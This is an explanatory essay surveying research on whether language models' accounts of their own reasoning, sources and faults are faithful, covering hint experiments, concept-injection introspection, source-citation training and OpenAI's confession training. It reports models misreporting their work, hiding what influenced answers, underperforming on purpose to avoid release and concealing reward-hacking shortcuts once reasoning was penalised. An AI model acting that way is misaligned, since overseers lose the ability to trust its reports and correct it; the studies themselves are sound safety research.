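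An agent's report may also claim more than its log proves. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create missing database tables, and reported that this ensured the tables would exist. The agent had added the calls, but the routine discarded every command because each began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Checking such a claim requires looking at the resulting state of the database as well as the log of the agent's actions.

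Another model can compare an agent's report with the record fairly well. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and their list of common errors. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims in their sample and flagged 2.2% of the faithful ones. The same model, given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, caught 59.7%. Some of the detector's false alarms came from too strict a standard of proof. In one case, it flagged a claim because the agent had not confirmed that an installation created a file, although the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file.

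Even a perfect record of what an agent opened does not show that it took in the contents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asks agents for a "receipt" that links each claim to a document, but notes that a receipt shows what an answer rests on, not why the model gave it. In 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs that accessed every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. Agents also failed to report about one in six planted defects even when all the evidence had appeared in their context.

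In one example, the proof task, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty proof. In some of its reports, the model restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. It may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced the usual version instead of checking the one in the file. In the same reports, it said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one in the file that lacked one. A log would show that the model had opened the file and received every line.

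## Models describing how they worked out an answer

A log can show whether an agent opened a file, but not how a model worked out a sum without writing anything down. To find that out, Anthropic traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The trace showed that the model had not used this method, which is the one children learn at school.

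### Two routes to 95

The model used two methods at the same time to add 36 and 59. One method was approximate, with features for numbers near 36 and near 59 activating a feature for totals near 92. The other used only the last digits, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for totals ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer.

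The schoolbook method adds the ones first because the carried 1 has to be included in the tens column. The model's approximate route did not depend on adding the last digits first, and the routes the researchers traced contain no step for carrying.

The last-digit features that helped produce the right answer work like a memorised table of single-digit sums, and the model also used them outside arithmetic questions. In a table of astronomical observations, they helped it predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a list of references, they supplied the last digit when the model worked out that volume 36 of a journal had appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped these features for the ones that add 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

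So the model knew that 36 + 59 is 95, in the sense that it gave a true answer by a reliable method, but its account of that method was wrong. The account is still a sound argument that the answer is right.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of adding. If so, its account resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who explained their choices with theories they already held. Someone who knew nothing about the model's internals would have guessed the same account.

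Other calculations by Claude show that the form of an account reveals little about how the model reached its answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out its steps, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, it also claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they hinted at the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to invent steps that led there. Finding no trace is weaker evidence than finding one, because the researchers' method captures only a fraction of the computation. Even so, a reader would have seen a tidy calculation each time, whether the model had followed it, had used a different but reliable method, or had probably just guessed.

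### Hints that change the answer

Tracing even a short calculation takes hours, so most researchers use a simpler test. They add something to a question that changes the model's answer, then check whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Miles Turpin and colleagues with introducing this method in 2023. Turpin's team arranged example questions so that the positions of the answers followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an expert. Models shifted towards the suggested answers but did not mention the suggestion in their step-by-step reasoning.

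Two years later, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues applied the method to models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. In the other cases, the models gave other reasons for the answer. This reasoning tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned the hint, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints learned to do so, but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

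Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models, most of them newer. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning openly relied on the hint. The table covers the five hints that added text to the question.

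| What the added text told the model | Answers changed | Reasoning credited the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

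Overall, the models credited the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were only weakly related to model size.

The lowest figure in the table may be too low, because an answer can change for reasons unrelated to the hint, leaving the model with no influence from the hint to report. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, which changed 186 of 5,976 answers. If 186 of the 650 answers in the first row also changed by chance, and the reasoning in those cases never credited the hint, then the reasoning credited the hint in about 50% of the other 464.

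The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard of judging and possibly an updated model. A second scoring method, which accepted phrases such as "the professor believes", raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. But a model can mention the professor without admitting that the hint influenced it, by claiming to have reached the same answer by itself.

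By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the question only asked the model to select an option, and a short answer may contain no explanation.

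### Explanations requested afterwards

When a user asks a model how it knows something, the model writes its explanation after answering. Such explanations seem to be less faithful than the reasoning that comes before an answer. In an experiment in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a sentence attributing a wrong option to an expert made models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the researchers then asked for an explanation, three of the four models credited the expert on at most 1.8% of the questions, and the fourth on 6.4%. Even if all these admissions concerned answers that the expert had changed, the models admitted the influence for at most about 3% of those answers, or 10% for the fourth model. An explanation that leaves out the expert is therefore almost no evidence that the expert had no influence.

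Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, give some reason to doubt that the models had simply lost track of the cause. The researchers asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Albert Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. In one version, the model should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and in a cruder version, because the model hated humans. The share of lists that contained the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the sentence.

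The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. With the cruder sentence, Qwen3-8B gave the real reason 1.0% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 5.1% and Qwen3-235B 17.9%. With the milder one, the rates were 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. In the other cases, the models made up reasons, such as wanting to include a variety of fields or not wanting Einstein to overshadow other scientists.

Qwen3-235B reported the presentable reason 70.9% of the time and the ugly one 17.9% of the time, even though both sentences were in the same place in its reasoning and had almost the same effect on its lists. Lack of access to the cause therefore can't have been the only obstacle. The researchers seem to have asked the follow-up question about every list, including the minority that still contained the item. That would make the rates too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1, but it would not explain the gap for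 Qwen3-235B, which left the item out more than 90% of the time with either sentence.

A model's explanation of its answer can be as unreliable when it admits a fault as when it makes an excuse. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six leading models could identify a teenager's writing, then told them the correct answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. In 603 sessions, the models blamed the text or the test only four times. The model that described its own bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

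### When written reasoning deserves more trust

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint experiments are too narrow a test. Reasoning that omits a hint may be an incomplete account of what the model did rather than a false one, and other tests show that such reasoning still influences the answer. This objection is fair when the hint is one of several influences. It is less convincing when the model gives a different reason for a change that the hint caused, as the models did when they explained why Einstein was missing.

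*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model could not do the task without it. For example, a model that cannot multiply two long numbers in one go has to write down partial results and use them. But it can pick an option that a professor recommends without writing anything, so any reasoning it adds may be unrelated to how it chose. Models trained to reason also mention influences on their answers more often than other models do, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). A long calculation that a model wrote before its answer is therefore better evidence of how it got the answer than an explanation it gives when a user asks later.

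### Planting a concept inside the model

All these experiments show models giving wrong accounts, but they do not show that models can never give right ones. A fair test of introspection needs an internal state that the experimenter knows about and that the model cannot infer from any text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created such states by concept injection. To inject the concept "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity as it prepared to talk about bread, subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated task.

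Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The first is accuracy, which the account of adding 36 and 59 fails. The second is grounding, which means the description must depend on the state it describes and change if that state changes. If a model calls itself a language model because its developers trained it to, the statement is accurate but not grounded in any self-inspection. The third is internality, which means this dependence must not run through the model's own output. A model that rereads its replies and notices that they keep mentioning bread has learned about itself in a way any reader could.

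The last criterion is metacognitive representation, which means that the model registers a fact about its state before putting it into words. Suppose an injection makes a model likely to write "love". If someone asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love", without having registered any fact about its state. Lindsey therefore told the models that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether they detected one. A model needs more than a tendency to write the word if it is to say yes before naming the concept. Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

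With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected it and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Even if the true false alarm rate were 3%, about the highest plausible rate given those 100 trials, the model would be nearly seven times as likely to report an injection when there was one as when there wasn't. A denial is much weaker evidence, because the model also failed to report most real injections. When the injected concept was "ocean", it once denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

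Lindsey also injected the same concepts during unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found that the injections did not simply make the model say yes more often. But the model's ability to recognise injected concepts depended heavily on the instructions. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

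Even the successful reports contained details that nobody could verify, such as a feeling that the thought was "overly intense". A report can be correct that a concept is present even if all its other details are made up.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model about an earlier answer. The model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident.

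The model could have worked this out by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" did not fit. To test this, Lindsey injected the concept "bread" into the model's activity at the sentence it had read before the forced reply. The visible text stayed the same, but Opus 4.1 now accepted the word as its own more often. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" after the forced reply, did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, much as source reports depended on the trace that Afendulev and colleagues found.

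After accepting the word, the model also made up a reason for having thought of it. This invented reason appeared in the same reply as a claim that drew on the model's earlier internal state. Lindsey found that the ability to draw on that earlier state relied most on a layer just past the middle of the model, while detecting injected thoughts relied most on one about two thirds of the way through. A model that is good at one kind of self-report may therefore be bad at another.

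### Predicting its own behaviour

If a model has private access to its own workings, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Felix Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models to predict how they would respond in hypothetical situations. Lindsey reports that these models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained to predict it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a model could do this by privately running through the hypothetical question and reading off the result. It would then have access that outsiders lack, without necessarily knowing why it responded as it did.

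Siyuan Song and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2025. A model may predict itself well for the same reason it predicts similar models well, since it resembles itself most closely. They asked models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared each model's reports with its own behaviour and that of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reports that similarity between models largely explained models' advantage in reporting on themselves. Song and colleagues therefore found no sign of privileged access to what a model knows about language. In related work, they argued that introspection should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

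Both results can be right, because Binder and colleagues trained models for the task and studied different behaviour. Later work supports the idea that training can connect a model's explanations to its behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to predict how their answers would change without a certain cue. The training examples described the original model, but as the trained model's behaviour changed, its explanations changed to match, which memorising the examples would not easily explain.

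### Guessing from the question

Singh and colleagues also examined experiments that seem to show models reading their own internal states. In one, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned towards what it remembered or towards a false claim in its context, such as "the capital of France is Rome". They sorted the results into three levels and showed the model some labelled examples. The model then predicted the level for new cases better than chance.

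Singh and colleagues then gave simple classifiers only the two names involved, "France" and "Rome", without access to the rest of the text or the model's processing. These classifiers did about as well as the models or better. For instance, the classifier correctly predicted how strongly Gemma-3-27B held to its memory 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model itself. The names alone apparently contain useful clues, perhaps because models hold more firmly to facts about familiar places. A model could use the same clues to predict which source it would follow without examining its own processing.

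Concept injection does not have this weakness, because the text is the same with and without an injection. But Singh and colleagues argue that the model may only notice that something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, every unusual trial was an injection trial, so detecting anything unusual would have given the same results as recognising the injection.

To separate the two, the researchers added trials in which they left the model's internal activity unchanged, but the text told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often labelled these trials as injections. Those labels alone prove little, because the only other option was that nothing had happened. But when the researchers added an option for manipulated text, Llama still chose among the options at close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing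 had happened.

Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders cannot alter those models' internal activity. They conclude only that detecting an injection does not establish introspection, which leaves open whether models are capable of it. A general signal that something is abnormal also cannot explain how Claude named the injected concept, although the injection might simply have made Claude more likely to write that word.

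### The parts that raise the alarm

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) later traced how an injection leads to a report. It found "gate" features late in the network that make the model more likely to answer no. An injected concept activates other features that suppress these gates, and the model then reports detecting the concept. This resembles the way a familiar name switches off the default refusal.

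In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model where the injection was, if anywhere. They used only the first word of the model's output, so it could not take clues from its own reply.

| Model | Found the altered word | Correctly reported no change |
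|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing at random among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. These averages are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. The averages also combine very different results from different versions of the task. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama reported a change in about 87% of the trials where there was no change.

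The researchers found two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Gate heads influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two router heads in a later layer help select the word it names. When the researchers restored the gate heads to the state they have without an injection, the model reported fewer changes, even if the router heads still carried the location. Redirecting the router heads to another word most often led the model to name that word instead.

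A general signal that something had changed could not produce these results, because it would not indicate where the change was. Random patterns of the same size did not help the models find the altered word, so the models were responding to more than the size of the disturbance. But locating a change may require very little self-knowledge, as Rubin and colleagues concluded from their similar test with altered sentences.

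Some of the remaining disagreement is about what introspection means. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states as states, and not only uses them. The defenders have shown that some reports depend on internal states that the text does not reveal, but critics have shown that several apparent successes don't require access to such states, and that a model can detect an injection without recognising what was injected. Neither group tested whether a model can say how it worked out a fact.

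### Decisions and reports that share computation

The study by Atkinson and colleagues, published in October, comes closer to that question because it concerns the reasons behind a model's choices. They trained models to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as washing machines for Gregor Samsa. Each character had a hidden set of five randomly chosen weights, for features such as price and noise. The value of a product *x* to a character was

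*U*(*x*) = Σ *p*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the weight for feature *i* and the fraction places that feature on a scale from 0 to 1. The models saw only which product the character preferred, never the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense could not supply them.

The researchers worked out which weights best explained a model's choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model what weights it had used, then measured the correlation between the two sets. They never trained the model to answer this question.

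After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind Qwen3-32B's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those behind its choices. By step 3,000, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. As with the sum, the model could at first do the task well but not describe how it did it. Its descriptions became accurate later, without any training in describing. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters also chose well but never came to describe their choices accurately, and the weights they reported tended to correlate negatively with the ones they used.

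Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can describe its preferences only if it stores them in layers early enough for its existing explanation mechanisms to use. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that described its preferences poorly even though it chose well. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers forced it to store the preferences early, and its reports became much more accurate.

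They then looked for a way to tell whether a model reports accurately without reading its report. They built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same new character and were good at choosing, but only one reported its weights accurately. For every model, they estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean that both tasks relied on the same components in the same proportions, and 0 that the patterns were unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the others.

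The researchers confirmed the overlap by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of their trained behaviour. This is the most direct evidence so far that a faithful report can draw on the same computation as the decision it describes.

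However, the researchers built every accurate reporter from the step-3,000 version of one model and every inaccurate one from the step-1,000 version, so some other difference between the versions could have contributed to the gap. The task, combining five numbers with one formula, is also much simpler than most of what people ask models to explain.

The measure separates groups better than individuals, because the scores of the two groups overlap. A high score is good evidence that a report is accurate, but a low score is only weak evidence that it is inaccurate. Some models reported their weights almost perfectly even though their decisions and reports seemed to share little computation. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which describes its decisions accurately without drawing on what produced them.

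## Training models to name their sources and admit their faults

Atkinson and colleagues found accurate reports that emerged without any training in reporting. Developers can also train models to report accurately. Researchers have tried this by teaching a model which document each fact came from and by rewarding a model for admitting what it did wrong.

### Labels on invented biographies

Ordinary training data has no label identifying the document a model is learning from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) added one in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They generated 100,000 short documents, each with an identifier and facts about two to four fictional people. One document stated that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams and gave facts about three other people. Its identifier, "bro-goo-aus-joh", was made from the four surnames.

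The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the documents and their identifiers. They then used half of the documents to teach it to give the source's identifier after each answer, and tested it on the other half. It answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and for 47.3% of those answers its first choice of identifier was also correct. Each fact came from only one document, and no other text mentions these people, so a correct identifier was always that of the document the model had learned from.

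The surname in a question could have revealed part of the identifier, but this explains only a little of the result. When the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers, the model still chose the correct one for 39.8% of its right answers.

When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model failed to connect it to individual facts, probably because it had learned to associate the identifier with the whole document. Repeating the identifier after every sentence solved this but made the training text about 80% longer. The model also had to be trained on each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time.

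The software made the model give an identifier after every answer and allowed only identifiers that existed. The model therefore cited a real document whether its answer was right or wrong, and the presence of a citation had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Avianca's lawyers became suspicious because they could not find the cases in Schwartz's brief. If a model like this one had supplied the citations, they would have found every source and would have had to read each one to find any errors.

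### Real documents and their titles

Real documents are longer than these biographies, overlap with one another, and word the same fact in different ways. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, along with invented documents that other researchers had written after the model's original training ended. The identifiers were titles, and the model could again cite only those in the collection.

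They compared two ways of teaching the titles. Passive Indexing adds the title to the end of the text. Active Indexing also gives the model practice questions and answers, which another model wrote about the documents. Some of these questions name a document and ask about its contents, which trains the model to recall a fact from its source. Others require an answer that combines several documents and cites a title after each statement, which trains the model to recall the source of a fact. The practice text was about seven times as long as the original documents.

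The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. For Wikipedia and web pages, precision is the share of citations that support their claim, and recall is the share of claims that the citations fully support. For papers and invented documents, each question had one correct source, so precision is the share of citations that match it, and recall is the share of questions for which the model cited it.

| Documents | Passive: precision | Passive: recall | Active: precision | Active: recall |
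|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 24.2% | 30.9% | 31.1% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 9.0% | 29.3% | 29.5% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 33.6% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 2.5% | 24.4% | 25.7% |

For scientific papers, Active Indexing raised citation precision from 2.4% to 32.6%, but answer accuracy rose only from 65.7 to 66.6 out of 100. The model knew about as much with either training method and differed mainly in whether it could name the paper. A wrong citation from the passively trained model was therefore very little reason to think its answer was wrong.

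GPT-4.1, a much stronger model that did not have this training, scored 93.0 for its answers about the papers and zero for its citations. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers could not restrict GPT-4.1 to titles in the collection, so it had to produce the right title unaided.

Larger models cited Wikipedia better with either method, but on the invented documents size helped only with Active Indexing. Precision on those documents rose from 10.5% for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 24.4% with 7 billion and 30.8% with 14 billion. With Passive Indexing, it stayed at about 2% for all three. Precision also rose with more practice text, and was still rising when that text reached 16 times the length of the original documents.

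Repeating the passive training helped the 7-billion-parameter model memorise the titles of invented documents, but did not teach it to name them as sources for its answers. When it saw a document's full text, it named the right title 74.6% of the time, up from 27.0%. When it saw only a question and its own answer, it named the right title 6.0% of the time, down from 7.8%. The actively trained model was right 95.2% of the time with the full text and 54.2% with only the question and answer.

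### Right answers with wrong titles

Even with Active Indexing, most citations were wrong, including some given with correct answers. Asked when Copenhagen's basketball season ended in 2023, one model correctly answered 19 May but cited the Wikipedia article on Copenhagen, which does not contain the date. The date came from an invented document about amateur sports in the city. Another model explained well why online communities decline as they grow, but cited a text about the far right in Canada for several of its points.

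The researchers call some of these errors "title lures", because the model seems to choose a title that sounds relevant. Relevant-sounding titles can't fully explain how the model cites, because in a version of the experiment with only the invented documents, precision was still about 40% for questions where many other titles resembled the answer more closely than the correct title did.

The model also made the opposite error, citing the right document but giving a wrong answer, in 6.2% of the examples that the researchers checked. In another 7%, it cited a document that supported its answer but was not the expected one, so the precision figures are slightly too low.

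These scores measure whether the cited document supports the claim, not whether the model learned the claim from it. Qwen2.5-7B had already learned much of Wikipedia, and 20.0% of its Wikipedia citations were sound before any indexing. For facts it already knew, the new training may only have attached a title, so the citation could be correct but unfaithful, as citations to retrieved passages can be. Huang and colleagues argue that with Active Indexing the supporting document is also the source, because the model studies each fact together with its title. I find this convincing for the invented documents, which the model could not have seen before, but less so for the rest.

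It is also unclear whether the method would work for everything a model has read. The documents came to about 390 million tokens, less than a thousandth of a trillion-token training set. With a good search program, a model that answered from retrieved documents got 62.2% of the questions about invented documents right, compared with 31.9% for the indexed model answering from memory. With a poor search program, the retrieval model's score fell to 19.8%, so memory is most useful as a fallback when search is poor.

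### Searching the training data instead

Anyone with access to a model's training data can look for the source of an answer without asking the model. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds training documents that contain the same strings of words as a model's output. It can search several trillion tokens while the user waits. Unlike a model's own citation, a match is always a real document from the training data.

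A match shows that the model could have learned those words from that document, but not that the document influenced the answer. Suppose the engineer's report and a forum post both date the small-town bridge to 1911, and the post uses the same wording as the model. OLMoTrace would find the post, but the model might have given the same date even if the post had never been in its training data.

The direct way to test whether a document influenced an answer is to train the model again without it and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for each answer would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the influence from how training examples change the model's weights. Tyler Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that the examples with the most estimated influence on an answer are not always the ones that state the fact. For instance, a page about other bridges of the period could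 make "1911" more likely without mentioning this one. They also found that as models and training sets grew, the influential examples were more often ones that stated the fact.

A missing match proves little as well, because the model may have learned the fact from a text that words it differently.

### A report graded only on honesty

A model that invents a fact has no source to name, but it could still say that it made the fact up. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, to do this in a separate report that the company calls a confession. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write the report. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls.

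A second model grades the confession only on honesty and completeness, and this grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for its answer and get additional reward for admitting that it cheated.

In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", but the counts were wrong, and a deliberately weak grader often accepted these labels. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model reported nearly all of its failures.

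*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to explain why a model might cheat on a task but then admit it. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model gets more reward on average by using the trick. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the grader half the time, but the model can easily show how its trick worked. If the grader accepts that admission more than half the time, the model gets more reward by confessing honestly.

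### What the 4.4% figure means

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average across the tests, the model broke an instruction and did not admit it in 4.4% of all cases. Quartz reported this figure as the share of violations that the model fails to confess, which would be a much stronger result. A model could score 4.4% by breaking instructions in 44% of cases and concealing a tenth of those violations, or by breaking them in 5% of cases and concealing 88%.

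*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 11 of the 12 tests, the model admitted at least half of its faults. Five of the tests concerned invented facts, and their combined results show how informative a confession was.

| What the answer contained | Model confessed to inventing | Model did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| An invented fact | 39.2% | 2.9% |
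| No invented fact | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model reported 93% of its inventions, but it also reported inventions in 21% of the answers that had none. When it reported an invention, there was a 78% chance that the answer contained one. When it reported none, there was a 94% chance that the answer had none, compared with 56% across all answers.

The absence of a confession therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 11 in favour of a clean answer, far higher than that of an ordinary confident account. The four figures add up to only 95.3%, but the ratio would still be about 5 even if every missing case were a concealed invention. A clean answer does not necessarily mean that the model knew the fact, because it may have declined to guess.

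These ratios also depend on how often the model makes something up, which it did in over two fifths of the test cases. It does so less often on everyday questions, so if it still confessed after a fifth of its clean answers, a larger share of its confessions would be false alarms.

Training seems to have improved an ability the model already partly had. Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, the training changed its confessions little. When it had behaved badly, the training made it more likely to report that it had broken an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure.

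The opposite happened in one test, which told the model that a score above 50% would prevent its release and so gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the cases that counted as failures to confess, the trained model's confession accurately reported the wrong answers but left out the reason for them, which was to stay below the limit. Someone who asks how a model reached its answer is asking for that reason.

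### Mistakes the model does not notice

In confession training, the grader rewards a supported account of what the model believes it did, so nobody needs to know whether the answer was right. OpenAI expects this to favour true accounts, because a coherent false one takes more effort to produce.

Training a model to admit its faults works when the model has some indication that it is guessing or cheating, but not when it is sincerely wrong. A model that has learned a false date for the bridge and takes it to be true will honestly report that it answered accurately. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from this sort of confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised its mistake.

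If a model does not confess, that is therefore better evidence that it was not knowingly guessing than that its answer is true. Confessions, like repeated questioning, do little to guard against errors that a model makes consistently.

A confession is also not designed to explain where an answer came from. Barak and colleagues gave confessions to monitors, which are models used to detect what influenced an answer, such as a hint in the question. In many cases, the monitors did worse with confessions than with the model's written reasoning. The researchers suggest this is because confessions are meant to report wrongdoing, and the tests were about influences. Following a hint may break no instruction, so a model could answer every question in the confession honestly without mentioning the hint.

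### What critics expect to go wrong

Several critics replied to the post by Barak and colleagues. One accepted that confessions probably work for obvious cheating today but doubted that they would keep working. An admission is easy to verify because the grader only has to check the fault the model points out, but a statement that nothing went wrong is as hard to verify as the original answer. If a model learns to say whatever a person would conclude from the visible evidence, its report will look the same as an honest one until the model does something a person would miss.

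Another critic argued that training may favour this imitation over the truth. The critic said that the report a well-informed reader would expect earns a reward whenever the honest report does, and also when the grader is mistaken and the honest report earns nothing. This argument is close to Sarkar's claim that a model's explanation is no better than an outsider's guess. Researchers had already studied the problem for several years under the name "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check.

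A model might also admit small faults and omit a serious one. Suppose the grader has a 0.1% chance of detecting a subtle trick but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an admission of it and marking the report down. The model then gets a higher reward on average by staying silent, even though the grader is meant to reward honesty. OpenAI's team is exploring heavy penalties for omissions and graders that can use more computation than the model they grade. These should help with faults that a grader can find by searching more thoroughly.

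Barak and colleagues point out that the confessing model can draw on its internal activity from the original answer, which an outside reader cannot see. They have not yet tested whether it does. They suggest a good test, which is to compare a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers. If the two were equally accurate, the model would probably be judging the text as an outside reader would.

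ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions could also lose their value if developers use them to train away the behaviour they reveal. Models would then be penalised for admitting faults, so training would favour those that conceal their faults as well as those that have none. To avoid this, OpenAI rewards the confession separately from the answer.

### A penalty on written reasoning

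Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, where a model can discuss its faults, during a training run. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

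Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared, but solutions with the marks of a shortcut became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Together, the two increases imply that the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not exposed to the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less.

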